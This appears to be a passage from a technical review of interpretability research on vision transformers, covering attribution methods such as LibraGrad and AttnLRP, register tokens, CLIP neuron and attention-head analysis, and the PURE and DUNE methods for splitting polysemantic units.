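Gradient times input works badly in ViTs. Achtibat and colleagues tested attribution methods on ViT-B/16 by comparing what happened when they removed the most relevant parts of a picture first and when they removed the least relevant parts first. A wider gap between the two results means a better attribution. Gradient times input scored 0.80, compared with 0.01 for a random order and about 6 for the best methods. The researchers blame *gradient shattering*, in which the gradient of a deep network becomes so erratic that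 the heat map looks like speckle. They found this noise pronounced in ViTs but saw none in language models, and suggest this may be because text is discrete. Gradient shattering also occurs in ReLU-based CNNs, so attention can't be its only cause.

Mehri and colleagues identify a different problem, which comes from multiplication and division. For $f = xy$ with $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, gradient times input gives $x$ a share of 4 × 3 = 12 and $y$ a share of 3 × 4 = 12. These add up to 24, twice the output. For $f = x/y$ with $x = 12$ and $y = 3$, the shares are 4 and −4, which add up to zero, although the output is 4.

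In a ViT, attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the tokens. GELU multiplies its input by a gate that depends on the same input. LayerNorm divides each token by its own spread, so doubling every entry of a token leaves the result practically unchanged, and the shares of the output that the gradient assigns to those entries nearly cancel. In each case, the gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes and is wrong only as a way to divide the output among the inputs.

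Attention is one of three causes of this difficulty, and the other two also occur in ConvNeXt. Mehri and colleagues report that their correction also helps on MLP-Mixer, an image model with no attention.

### Correcting the backward pass

The LibraGrad method changes only how the gradient passes backwards, so the network's output stays the same. It treats the attention weights, GELU's gate and LayerNorm's divisor as constants. With these fixed, the computation for a given picture is a weighted sum, so the contributions add up exactly, as they do in a CNN.

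How much LibraGrad helps depends on the method it is applied to. The score for FullGrad+, which combines gradient times input from every layer and also counts the constants, rose from 48.1 to 62.8 in the test on four datasets. The score for plain gradient times input rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on one dataset, a collection of X-rays, it fell from 25.5 to 21.6. That drop is an exception to the universal improvement Mehri and colleagues describe. Because LibraGrad follows only the values, it would give the third token in the example a contribution of zero.

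AttnLRP tries to include the scores. It belongs to a family of methods called *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which start with the output and pass it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs of each step. Where a weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives half to each. It then passes the weights' half back to the scores:

$$R_{S_i} = S_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

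Here $R$ is a quantity's share of the output. With scores of 2, 0 and 2, the output of 1.87 splits into 0.94 for the first token's value and 0.94 for its weight. The formula turns the weight's share into 1.00 for the first score and −0.88 for the third, and a constant absorbs the rest. The table compares these shares with *leave-one-out*, the drop in output after removing a token and recomputing everything.

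| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only (as in LibraGrad) | 1.87 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, value and score together | 1.93 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.87 | −0.13 | −1.65 |

AttnLRP detects that the third token lowers the output, though it gives only about half the effect of removing it. (In a full model, half of each score's share would go to the token that issued the query.)

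The size of the share is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 1 to all three scores changes neither the attention weights nor the output, but it moves the third token's share from −0.88 to −1.32. A ViT can contain such a shift without affecting its answers, because adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount.

You et al. prove a related weakness in the rule for multiplication, which is that the shares it assigns depend on the order in which the network multiplies. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 in any order. But if the network computes 2 × 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers shares of 6, 6 and 12, and if it computes 3 × 4 first, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. They also built two small networks that used a simplified attention without softmax and computed the same function in different orders. The networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. In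 standard attention, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so this test doesn't carry over.

It is less clear how much the missing score effects matter in practice. Achtibat and colleagues tested both approaches on ViT-B/16:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Value-only LRP | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP, which tests 2,000 altered copies of each picture | 4.71 |
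| Value-only LRP with noise damping | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with noise damping | 6.19 |

The damping gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the unit's own output. It added 3.53 points to the value-only method, and including the attention scores added another 0.13. On this evidence, noise is the larger problem when attributing a ViT's class scores. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters.

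You et al. compared both methods with leave-one-out on BERT, a language model, and including the scores made the results worse on short texts. There, the value-only method had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, and AttnLRP had 0.22. On longer reviews they were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The softmax formula relies on a straight-line approximation, so it probably estimates the effects of the scores poorly. The results don't show that those effects are negligible, because leave-one-out includes them. Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation.

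The methods also rank differently across published tests. AttnLRP came first in the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues, but it scored 40.6 in the one by Mehri and colleagues, below raw attention. The two tests differ, and different settings may also explain part of the disagreement, since Achtibat and colleagues warn that users have to tune the damping for each model.

All of these scores concern the network's final answer, but the same backward pass can also start at a hidden neuron. Achtibat and colleagues did this in a language model. For a neuron that promotes words such as "freezing", the pass picked out words about cold weather. For ViTs, Kim and colleagues extended LibraGrad to intermediate units and used it to choose small sets of residual-stream neurons to reproduce the class score. Averaged over sets of different sizes, neurons chosen with ordinary gradients reproduced 26.3 per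 cent of the score in a ViT trained on labels, and neurons chosen with corrected gradients reproduced 61.4 per cent. In the CLIP model, the figure rose only from 30.2 to 32.4 per cent. Correcting the gradients can evidently make a large difference to which neurons look important, but not in every ViT.

### How far information travels

Many studies of ViT neurons skip attribution and assume that what made a neuron fire lies in the patch where its value is highest. This is certain only before the first attention layer. After that, whether the assumption holds depends on how far the attention heads have learned to carry information.

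*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) measured the average distance between a patch and the places each attention head attends to. In the lowest layers, some heads attended locally and others across most of the image, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found. In the highest layers, all the heads were global. The paper also computed how strongly the centre of each layer's feature map depends on each pixel. The region of influence grew gradually through the layers of a ResNet, but in a ViT it was larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through.

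Training strongly affects whether attention heads are local, meaning that they attend mostly to nearby patches. Raghu and colleagues found local heads in the early layers of large ViTs pretrained on 300 million images, but not in the same models trained only on ImageNet. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, got local heads from 50,000 small images by changing the training recipe. They measured each head's average attention distance on a scale from 0, where every patch attends only to itself, to 1, the length of the image's diagonal. Attention spread evenly over their 8 × 8 grid would score 0.42.

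The lowest score for any head was 0.316 with a basic training recipe and 0.008 with a modern one. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, caused the difference. Every recipe with it produced a head at 0.024 or below, while no recipe without it produced one below 0.21. Adjacent patches are 0.10 apart on this scale, so a head at 0.008 keeps at least 92 per cent of its patch-to-patch weight on the patch itself and moves hardly anything between patches. These scores describe only the most local head in each network, but two ViTs with the same architecture can still differ greatly in how soon they mix distant parts of a picture.

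### Where ViTs keep their place

Global attention doesn't necessarily erase a token's connection with its patch. Raghu and colleagues compared the tokens in a ViT's final block with the patches of the input image, using a measure of how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. The ResNet preserved location less well, since each position in its last layers was about equally similar to a broad area of the image.

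Shortcuts partly explain why a ViT's patch tokens keep information about their own locations. Relative to what a layer adds, the shortcut carries a much larger signal in a ViT than in a ResNet, especially for patch tokens in the second half of the ViT. The class token also helps, because the patch tokens then don't have to carry the final answer. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to average its patch tokens instead, as a ResNet averages its positions, localisation became clearly weaker. The location of a neuron's peak is therefore probably a better guide to what made it fire in a ViT with a class token than in one that averages.

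Features in the early layers can be very local. Kim and colleagues describe a detector for L-shaped corners that fires when a corner lies inside one patch but not when the same corner is split across several. The position detectors they describe are confined to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and become more diffuse with depth.

Even so, a particular neuron may respond to something outside the token's own patch, because its activation depends on only one direction in the token's 768-dimensional space. The token as a whole can closely resemble its patch while that one direction carries information from the other side of the image.

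### Patches that hold something else

Some tokens keep almost no connection to their patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens with unusually long vectors (high norms), mainly in uninformative background areas. They conclude that the network reuses these tokens for internal computations. A patch of plain sky has little content worth keeping, so the network can overwrite it with information about the whole image.

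Labeling neurons from their most active patches could be badly misleading. If a neuron responds to image-wide information that a dog is present, its strongest response may be on a patch of sky above the dog. Cropping its top images to the most active patches would then give skies, walls and lawns. The neuron would look like a detector for blank surfaces, or like a polysemantic neuron if some of the crops showed dogs.

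To fix this, Darcet and colleagues add *register tokens*, which belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to keep this information. They report that registers remove the artefacts entirely and make the attention maps smoother. But the model has to train with them from the beginning. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids that by tracing the high-norm tokens to specific neurons and editing those neurons' activations in a finished model. Labelling these neurons by their top-activating patches could mislead, because the patches would presumably show dull backgrounds, while the neurons' function is to create the high-norm tokens.

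It isn't settled what the high-norm tokens contain. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that features in registers are more coherent and closer to high-level concepts, while those in high-norm patch tokens more often concern structure or texture. If so, registers don't simply take over what the patch tokens held. The definition of an outlier may also affect the findings. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, which is about four of ViT-B/16's 196 patches. This cut-off finds outliers in every model, so further tests are needed to show that these tokens behave differently from the others.

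Registers make the patch tokens easier to interpret by moving image-wide information out of them and into the registers, but that information still needs to be explained. Models often discard the registers at the end, but *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images together, keeps them and uses them to exchange information between images. A register doesn't correspond to any patch, so when a neuron fires on one, there is nothing to crop, and finding which parts of the image the information came from again requires attribution through attention.

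## Do attention heads mix concepts too, and what do they do with a neuron's output?

When an MLP neuron in ViT-B/16 fires on a patch, its only output is a fixed vector of 768 numbers, scaled by the neuron's activation and added to that patch's token. If the network computes its answer from the class token, this output has no effect on the answer until an attention head in a later layer moves it there. The effect of a neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars therefore depends on those later heads and whether they keep concepts separate.

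### From a neuron to the output

A neuron can also fire on the class token, where its output can contribute directly to the model's output. In CLIP, neurons contribute very little this way. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the direct contribution of all the MLP layers with its average over ImageNet's validation images. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent in ViT-B/16, and by less than two points in two larger models. Nearly all of the direct effect on the output came from the last four attention layers.

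The same researchers then followed the neurons' indirect route. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, define a neuron's *second-order effect* as the part of its output that later heads carry to the class token and that then goes straight to the output. Leaving aside normalisation, the effect of neuron $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{l,m,s} \big(h_j(s)\,A^{l,m}_{0s}\big)\,\big(P\,W_O^{l,m}W_V^{l,m}u_j\big)$$

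The sum runs over every later layer $l$, head $m$ and token $s$. The neuron's value at token $s$ is $h_j(s)$, and $A^{l,m}_{0s}$ is the attention weight the head gives that token when it updates the class token. The neuron writes the vector $u_j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $P$ maps the result into CLIP's shared space for pictures and captions.

The left-hand bracket is a single number that changes with the picture, and the right-hand bracket is a vector that depends only on the learned weights. Each head has its own matrices, so two heads can turn the same neuron's output into different vectors. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2 on one patch, and one head turns its output into (1, 0) while another turns it into (0, 1). If the heads' attention weights on the patch are 0.5 and 0.1, the combined effect is (1, 0.2). In a picture where the neuron's value is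 still 2 but the attention weights are swapped, the effect is (0.2, 1).

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect in CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a multiple of one fixed direction plus a constant, and classification accuracy barely changed. But in layer 9 the best single direction accounted for only 48.2 per cent of the variation in the effects. The rest may cancel out over thousands of neurons, or may not matter for telling ImageNet's classes apart, so one direction could still describe an individual neuron poorly.

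Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of the pictures, and replacing its effect on the rest with an average left accuracy almost unchanged. The neurons with the largest effects were in layers 8 to 10 of 12, just before or among the attention layers that contribute most to the output.

How much these neurons matter depends on how one removes them. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let the later layers recompute, accuracy was 52.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage. The lower figure reflects how much the model normally relies on these second-order effects, while the higher one is a better guide to what would happen if an auditor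 switched the neurons off.

### Yachts, cabriolets and a Bullmastiff

The effects lie in CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, so they can be described in words. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues searched a large pool of words and short descriptions for a small set whose weighted sum approximated the neuron's direction. For one neuron in layer 9, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top pictures included both cars and boats.

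They call these neurons polysemantic, but this one may represent a single concept, expensive vehicles. Yachts, motorhomes and cabriolets all fit, and Cirrus is a make of light aircraft as well as a cloud. When full descriptions were used instead of words, the same neuron matched a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds of a Bullmastiff's neck. "Luxury" might cover the limousine and the suit, but it hardly fits the dog. Other neurons look much less mixed, such as one that matched "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all suggest winter.

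The length of such a list is weak evidence of how mixed a neuron is, because the method used up to 128 texts per neuron and would produce a list for almost any direction. A better test is whether the overlaps affect what CLIP does. Gandelsman and colleagues took pairs of classes, such as dog and deer, and chose the 100 neurons most relevant to telling them apart. From the neurons' word lists, they collected words that pushed towards the wrong class, excluding that class's synonyms. They then had a language model write captions combining these words with the right class, and an image generator make pictures from the captions.

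CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. The average was 0.3 with words from randomly chosen neurons and 3.3 with words whose CLIP vectors best matched the difference between the classes. For four other pairs of classes, the method caused CLIP to misclassify 5 to 8 pictures in 100. The word lists evidently capture something that influences CLIP's classifications. But each attack pooled 100 neurons, so the results don't show that any single neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

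The second-order effect also leaves out a neuron's influence through later MLP neurons and through later queries and keys, where its output can redirect attention without contributing any content. It would not include, for example, the mirror's effect in drawing attention away from the lipstick.

### The same channel through different heads

CLIP also comes in a ResNet version, which ends with an attention layer where an ordinary ResNet would average over positions. This lets researchers see what heads do with a CNN channel. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split each channel's effect on the output into one part for each head.

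For a given channel and head, the effect is always a multiple of the same fixed vector, so describing each channel-head pair by one direction left accuracy unchanged at 70.7 per cent. Combining the heads and giving each channel only one direction lowered accuracy to 66.9 per cent, and using four directions per channel raised it to 70.0 per cent. Heads do turn the same channel's output into different effects, but ignoring those differences preserves most of this network's classification accuracy.

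One channel responded to butterflies in general, but the pictures where it had the most effect through one head showed butterflies on clothing. Splitting a channel's effect by head can therefore separate some of the concepts it combines, though Bu and Gandelsman report that the channel-head pairs are still polysemantic. They also found that far more pairs than channels had closely related pictures in their top ten. But each channel forms a pair with each of dozens of heads, so the higher count doesn't show that a typical pair is less polysemantic than a typical channel.

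### Heads with recognisable jobs

An attention head outputs a vector rather than a single number, so we shouldn't expect it to represent only one concept. A head that carried information about every colour and nothing else would still count as disentangled, because it would have a single function.

Some heads in CLIP come close to this. To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues recorded its contribution to the model's output for many pictures and compared these contributions with 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by a chatbot. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's contributions. It then removes that direction from both the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

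They applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L. One head's top descriptions were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", which suggests it deals with shape. Others seemed to specialise in colours, textures, letters, places or the number of objects.

When 60 descriptions per head replaced the heads' outputs, the model classified 72.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.3 per cent for the original. This is weak evidence for the labels, because each head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so its output varies along only about 64 directions. Almost any 60 different descriptions fitted to that space would cover most of it.

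A test on Waterbirds is more convincing. This dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to go by the background. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as location heads with averages, and measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background:

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
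|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads improved bird recognition in all three models, and by more than removing random heads did. The labels are therefore at least partly accurate about what these heads contribute. The heads may still carry more than location, since removing a head that also had another function would improve the score as long as that function didn't matter for recognising birds.

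Many heads had no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that some heads make sense only in combination. Bu and Gandelsman used the same algorithm on three heads in the CLIP ResNet and got much less coherent results. The top words for one head were "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery".

### Several jobs in one head, and one job across several

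The strongest evidence that heads mix functions comes from language models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used an auxiliary model to split GPT-2 small's attention output into learned features, then looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. The study concludes that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two tasks.

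That figure could be too high, since a single stray feature among the ten disqualifies a head, and the auxiliary model can learn misleading features. The researchers also tested one head without relying on those features. They built a separate dataset for each of two tasks and removed the heads in its layer one at a time. Removing this head did the most damage on both tasks.

Several heads can also share one job. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes, by analogy with neurons, that a model has more elementary attention operations than heads, so one head contains several operations and one operation extends over several heads. It calls this *attention superposition*. About 25 per cent of the operations it extracted from language models were spread across multiple heads. It also cites a constructed example in which five known operations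 share two heads.

It is harder to show that attention heads in trained models mix concepts for the same reason that toy networks pack features together. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, set out to find real cases of attention superposition but leaves finding them to future work. It also reports that the researchers who proposed the idea in 2023 later doubted their toy example. Several heads that behave similarly could instead be redundant.

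It is also unclear whether larger models have more mixed heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, says they appear to have more because each head performs more functions. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) compared the TextSpan labels of heads in six CLIP models and found the larger models generally easier to interpret. The CLIP result is more relevant to vision, but it measures how coherent a head's labels are, and a head with coherent labels for its main function can also have a smaller one.

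### Modular or distributed heads

TextSpan and the second-order effect both concern the content that heads move, with the attention weights taken as given. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines what sets those weights, and whether each head has its own role or roles are spread over many heads.

The method first splits each patch token into three parts. One is the average over all pictures and positions. The second is the average at that patch's position minus the overall average, which counts as position. The third is the remainder, which varies from picture to picture and counts as content.

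It then splits each head's matching of queries and keys into up to 64 *modes*:

$$q_t\cdot k_s = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_t)(v_i\cdot x_s)$$

Each mode pairs a direction $u_i$ in the query token with a direction $v_i$ in the key token, and $\sigma_i$ is the mode's strength. By applying a mode to the content and position parts of each token separately, we can measure how much it matches content with content, position with position, or content with position. A content-position mode might link an animal's ear with a particular region of the picture.

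The study applied this method to 5,000 ImageNet images in a ViT-B/16 trained on labels and a DINOv2 model of the same size, each with 9,216 modes. In both networks, most of the matching involved content. DINOv2 used more content-with-position matching in every layer and spread its matching over more modes. In the ViT trained on labels, a few modes dominated each head.

The study reports that heads fall into content, position and mixed types, and concludes that analysing them one by one is worthwhile. Its appendix, however, reports finer specialisation in individual modes, with different modes of the same head supporting different kinds of exchange. If so, a head often combines several simpler operations.

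Even the modes may look purer than they are. The study compares each mode's share of a head's position matching with its share of the head's content matching. A mode that supplies most of a head's position matching can therefore count as a position mode even if position hardly affects that head's scores. The study also doesn't fully separate position from content. It counts whatever the top patches have in common on average as position, which can include sky because photographs often have it at the top.

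More importantly for polysemanticity, this measure counts everything that varies between pictures as "content". It would class both a head that dealt only with dogs and a head that matched dogs with dogs and violins with violins as pure content heads.

### Charging heads for what they write

Instead of taking apart a finished ViT, one can train a network whose heads have less to say. In the study that compared ViT-Tiny with and without attention, Murphy also trained versions between these extremes. He placed a bottleneck after each of the network's 36 heads, just before its output enters the residual stream. The bottleneck converts the head's output for each patch into a random message and then reconstructs an output from it. Training minimises

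$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{\text{heads, patches}} \mathrm{KL}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss. KL measures how far a message's distribution is from a fixed default. It sets an upper limit on how much information the messages carry, in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A head that sends the default message for every patch costs nothing and conveys nothing. Raising $\beta$ makes information more expensive.

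Without attention, the network classified 69.2 per cent of pictures correctly. Letting attention pass about one nat of information for every ten patches raised this by one or two points, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each further point required multiplying the information by a constant factor. With no penalty on information, the network came within about a point of the ordinary ViT's 78.2 per cent.

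The penalty also determined how many heads took part. At $\beta = 10$, only one head ever sent a message of more than 0.01 nats. The number of such heads rose to four at $\beta = 4$, 14 at $\beta = 1$, and all 36 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The single active head at $\beta = 10$ seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the same picture, such as parts of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 or 64 other places, and the head's message for that patch shifted further as the number of copies grew. Networks trained from three different random starting points all developed a head of this kind. One of the four heads in the $\beta = 4$ network showed no such response, so copying patches doesn't disturb every head.

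This is good causal evidence for what one head does, but it comes from an extremely restricted network. As $\beta$ decreased and the restriction loosened, the heads' functions became more varied and harder to interpret one at a time. Murphy found few close matches between the four heads at $\beta = 4$ and the 14 at $\beta = 1$. A head's function in a restricted network is therefore not a reliable guide to the heads of a less restricted one, let alone an ordinary ViT. The networks were also small and averaged their patches instead of using a class token.

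### Clean neurons, mixed heads

Suppose someone replaced every polysemantic neuron in a ViT with units that each had one meaning, without changing what the network computes. The lipstick-and-boar neuron would become a lipstick unit and a boar unit. If a later attention head carried information about both, the two concepts would still be mixed on the way to the network's answer.

A head gives each token one weight, which applies to everything the head reads from that token. It can't give lipstick a high weight and boars a low one if both are in the same patch. If they are in different patches, more weight on one leaves less for the other, as with the lipstick and the mirror. A boar elsewhere in the picture can then reduce how much of the lipstick unit's output reaches the next token without changing the unit's value.

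An auditor who had only the clean units would see the lipstick unit fire and its effect shrink, but nothing in the unit would explain why. She would need to know that the head also responds to boars. Removing the head wouldn't tell her this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing a head shows that it matters, but not which of its functions was responsible. If several heads carried the lipstick information, removing one might have almost no effect. To follow information through a ViT, she would have to separate the operations inside and across heads as well as the concepts inside neurons.

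## How can a mixed neuron be split into single-concept units?

There are two main ways to separate the concepts a neuron mixes. One is to split the neuron according to the inputs that activate it, so that the lipstick-and-boar neuron becomes a lipstick unit and a boar unit that add up to the original. The other, which sparse autoencoders use, is to search the whole layer for directions that each represent one concept, whether or not they line up with any neuron.

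### Sorting pictures by what drove the neuron

Lipsticks and boars probably reach their shared neuron by different routes. If the previous layer has some channels for bristly fur and others for glossy surfaces, boars will drive the neuron through the fur channels and lipsticks through the glossy ones. Dreyer and colleagues built *PURE* on this assumption. For each of a neuron's 100 top-activating images, they estimate how much each channel $i$ in the previous layer contributed to neuron $k$:

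$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations. This is gradient times input, which gives noisy results across a whole ViT, but here it only has to cross the step between two neighbouring layers of a ResNet. Each picture now has a list of contributions, and a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups. The centre of each group is a "virtual" neuron. To find out which meaning a new picture triggers, one computes its contributions and looks for the nearest centre.

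An earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer instead. In ResNet-101, PURE's groups were better separated than this method's, as judged by CLIP embeddings of the cropped pictures, and almost as well separated as groups made by clustering DINOv2 embeddings of the crops, which sorts the pictures directly by appearance. One neuron shows why clustering contributions works better than clustering activations. It responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its pictures also contain boats or aeroplanes. These objects change the layer's activations, so the older method treats the pictures as very different, although the neuron responded to the vegetation in all of them.

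PURE leaves the network unchanged, which limits what people can do with its results. An auditor could learn that an image triggered the neuron's boar meaning, but the network has no separate boar unit to switch off.

### Rewiring a channel

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned the virtual units into real ones. They worked on the last stage of ResNet-50 and used ImageNet's class labels to find channels to split. A channel was a candidate if it mattered to the scores of at least two classes. For each class, they averaged the previous layer's contributions to the channel. If the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they called the channel polysemantic. A dog-head channel would matter to many breeds, but similar inputs would drive it each time, so it should not count as polysemantic. Channel 1660, which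 matters to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47.

The next step sorts the channel's incoming connections. Let $A$ be the total input through connections that matter mainly for clocks, $B$ the total through those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $S$ the total through the rest. The new clock channel receives $A+S$ and the new cauliflower channel $B+S$. This counts $S$ twice, so a third channel carries $S$ alone and the network subtracts it:

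$$(A+S) + (B+S) - S = A+B+S$$

The total equals the original channel's input, so the network's answers stay the same.

Hesse and colleagues did this for every channel in the layer that met their definition. The new channels averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original channel's activation on pictures of their own concept, and −9 and −21 per cent on pictures of the other concept. The values above 100 offset the negative ones because the parts must add up to the original. The third channel stayed close to zero, so little of the original channels' response depended on inputs that the two concepts share.

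This method separates concepts cleanly, but only when the class labels reveal the mixture. ImageNet has no class for vegetation on the horizon, for example, and the method would miss a mixture of two unrelated concepts that both appear in pictures of one class. Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in late layers, where features are closer to the classes. They tested it only on pairs of concepts.

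### DUNE's four steps

*DUNE* ("disentangling units with no error") combines PURE's unlabelled clustering with rewiring and extends the approach to ViTs. In a ViT, each unit it splits is one of the 768 values that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Each value is a weighted sum of the layer's 3,072 MLP neurons, which DUNE treats as the previous layer.

The method begins by collecting the positions or tokens where the unit is most active. The main experiments took two random tokens from each ImageNet training picture, about 2.6 million in total, and kept the 400,000 that activated each unit most, roughly 16 per cent. A sample this large can include concepts that activate the unit too weakly to appear among its top 30 or 50 images.

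For each token, DUNE then computes a *contribution vector*:

$$c = W_u \odot q$$

Here $q$ holds the upstream units' activations, $W_u$ holds unit $u$'s weights on them, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of $c$ sum exactly to the unit's value, apart from a constant. DUNE scales each vector to length 1 so that the clustering depends on which upstream units contributed, not on how strongly they fired. It then clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number in advance and leaves out stray points. The representative $\tilde r^{(c)}$ of cluster $c$ is the average of its vectors, again scaled to length 1.

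The third step divides the weights among $K$ subunits, one per cluster. For each upstream unit $j$, DUNE compares the sizes of the entries $\tilde r_j^{(c)}$. If they are clearly larger for one cluster, or for a small set $S$ of clusters, only the corresponding subunits receive the weight. Otherwise all of them share it:

$$w_j^{(c)} = \begin{cases} W_{u,j}/|S| & \text{if } S \text{ clearly leads and } c \in S\\ 0 & \text{if } S \text{ clearly leads and } c \notin S\\ W_{u,j}/K & \text{if there is no clear leader}\end{cases}$$

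For each unit, DUNE tries 20 values for the margin that counts as a clear lead and keeps the one that best makes each subunit respond to its own cluster and not to the others.

Finally, the network adds the subunits together. Their weights sum to $W_u$, so their values sum to the original unit's value for every input.

Suppose a unit has three upstream units with weights 2, 1.5 and 1. Their activations are (3, 0, 1) on a lipstick token and (0, 4, 1) on a boar token. Multiplying by the weights gives the contribution vectors (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1). The first upstream unit is specific to lipsticks, the second to boars, and the third to neither.

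| | Weights | Value on the lipstick token | Value on the boar token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2, 1.5, 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Lipstick subunit | 2, 0, 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Boar subunit | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Unlike the original unit, the subunits can distinguish the tokens. If the third upstream unit had supplied most of the activation in both cases, the two subunits would have had nearly equal values and the split would have done little to separate the tokens.

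We can't tell how many meanings a unit has from the number of subunits it is split into. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units in DINOv2's last layer (88 per cent), but these units aren't necessarily all polysemantic. The count depends on the minimum cluster size, which the user sets, usually to 1,000 tokens. The researchers adjusted this minimum or the number of tokens to match the size of the methods they were comparing with. Two clusters can also reflect different ways of activating a unit with the same concept.

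### DUNE's results in ViTs and in one CNN

*DUNE* reports two main numerical measures of how well each unit matches a single concept. The *C-Score* is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most, with more weight on the strongest. Similarity is measured between the network's own vectors at the position where the unit peaks in each image. *SIM@1* tests whether one concept can predict the unit's behaviour. It is the correlation between the unit's activations on new images and a separate vision-language model's estimates of how strongly those images show the unit's best-fitting concept. Unlike the C-Score, it includes images that activate the unit weakly.

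| Network | C-Score, before and after | SIM@1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/14 trained as DINOv2 | 36.2 → 64.9 | 10.5 → 34.1 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 36.4 → 71.1 | 11.3 → 42.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a CNN | 9.9 → 32.7 | 18.2 → 18.5 |

Classification accuracy necessarily stayed the same in all three networks. A control that divided each unit's weights at random would also have preserved accuracy, but its C-Score was only 35.7 and its SIM@1 only 13.4 in DINOv2. Having more units to choose from therefore doesn't explain DUNE's improvement in that network.

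Even after the improvement, a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. The C-Score makes the subunits look purer, but it favours methods that build their units from the vectors it uses to compare pictures. One such method had a C-Score of 80.1 in DINOv2, well above DUNE's, but a SIM@1 of only 25.7.

In ConvNeXt V2, the top pictures became more alike, but a single concept predicted the units' activations no better than before. The researchers also asked three vision-language models which of two sets of top pictures was more coherent. Based on their answers, DUNE ranked first of 12 methods for the ViT trained on labels and second for DINOv2, but fourth of six for ConvNeXt V2. Because the comparison included only one CNN, it is unclear whether DUNE generally works less well on CNNs or this network is unusual.

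ConvNeXt's original units had a higher SIM@1 than those of either ViT. This somewhat supports the claim that ViT units are more mixed, but the networks also differ in training. The C-Scores support the opposite conclusion, but they aren't comparable between networks because each relies on the network's own vectors.

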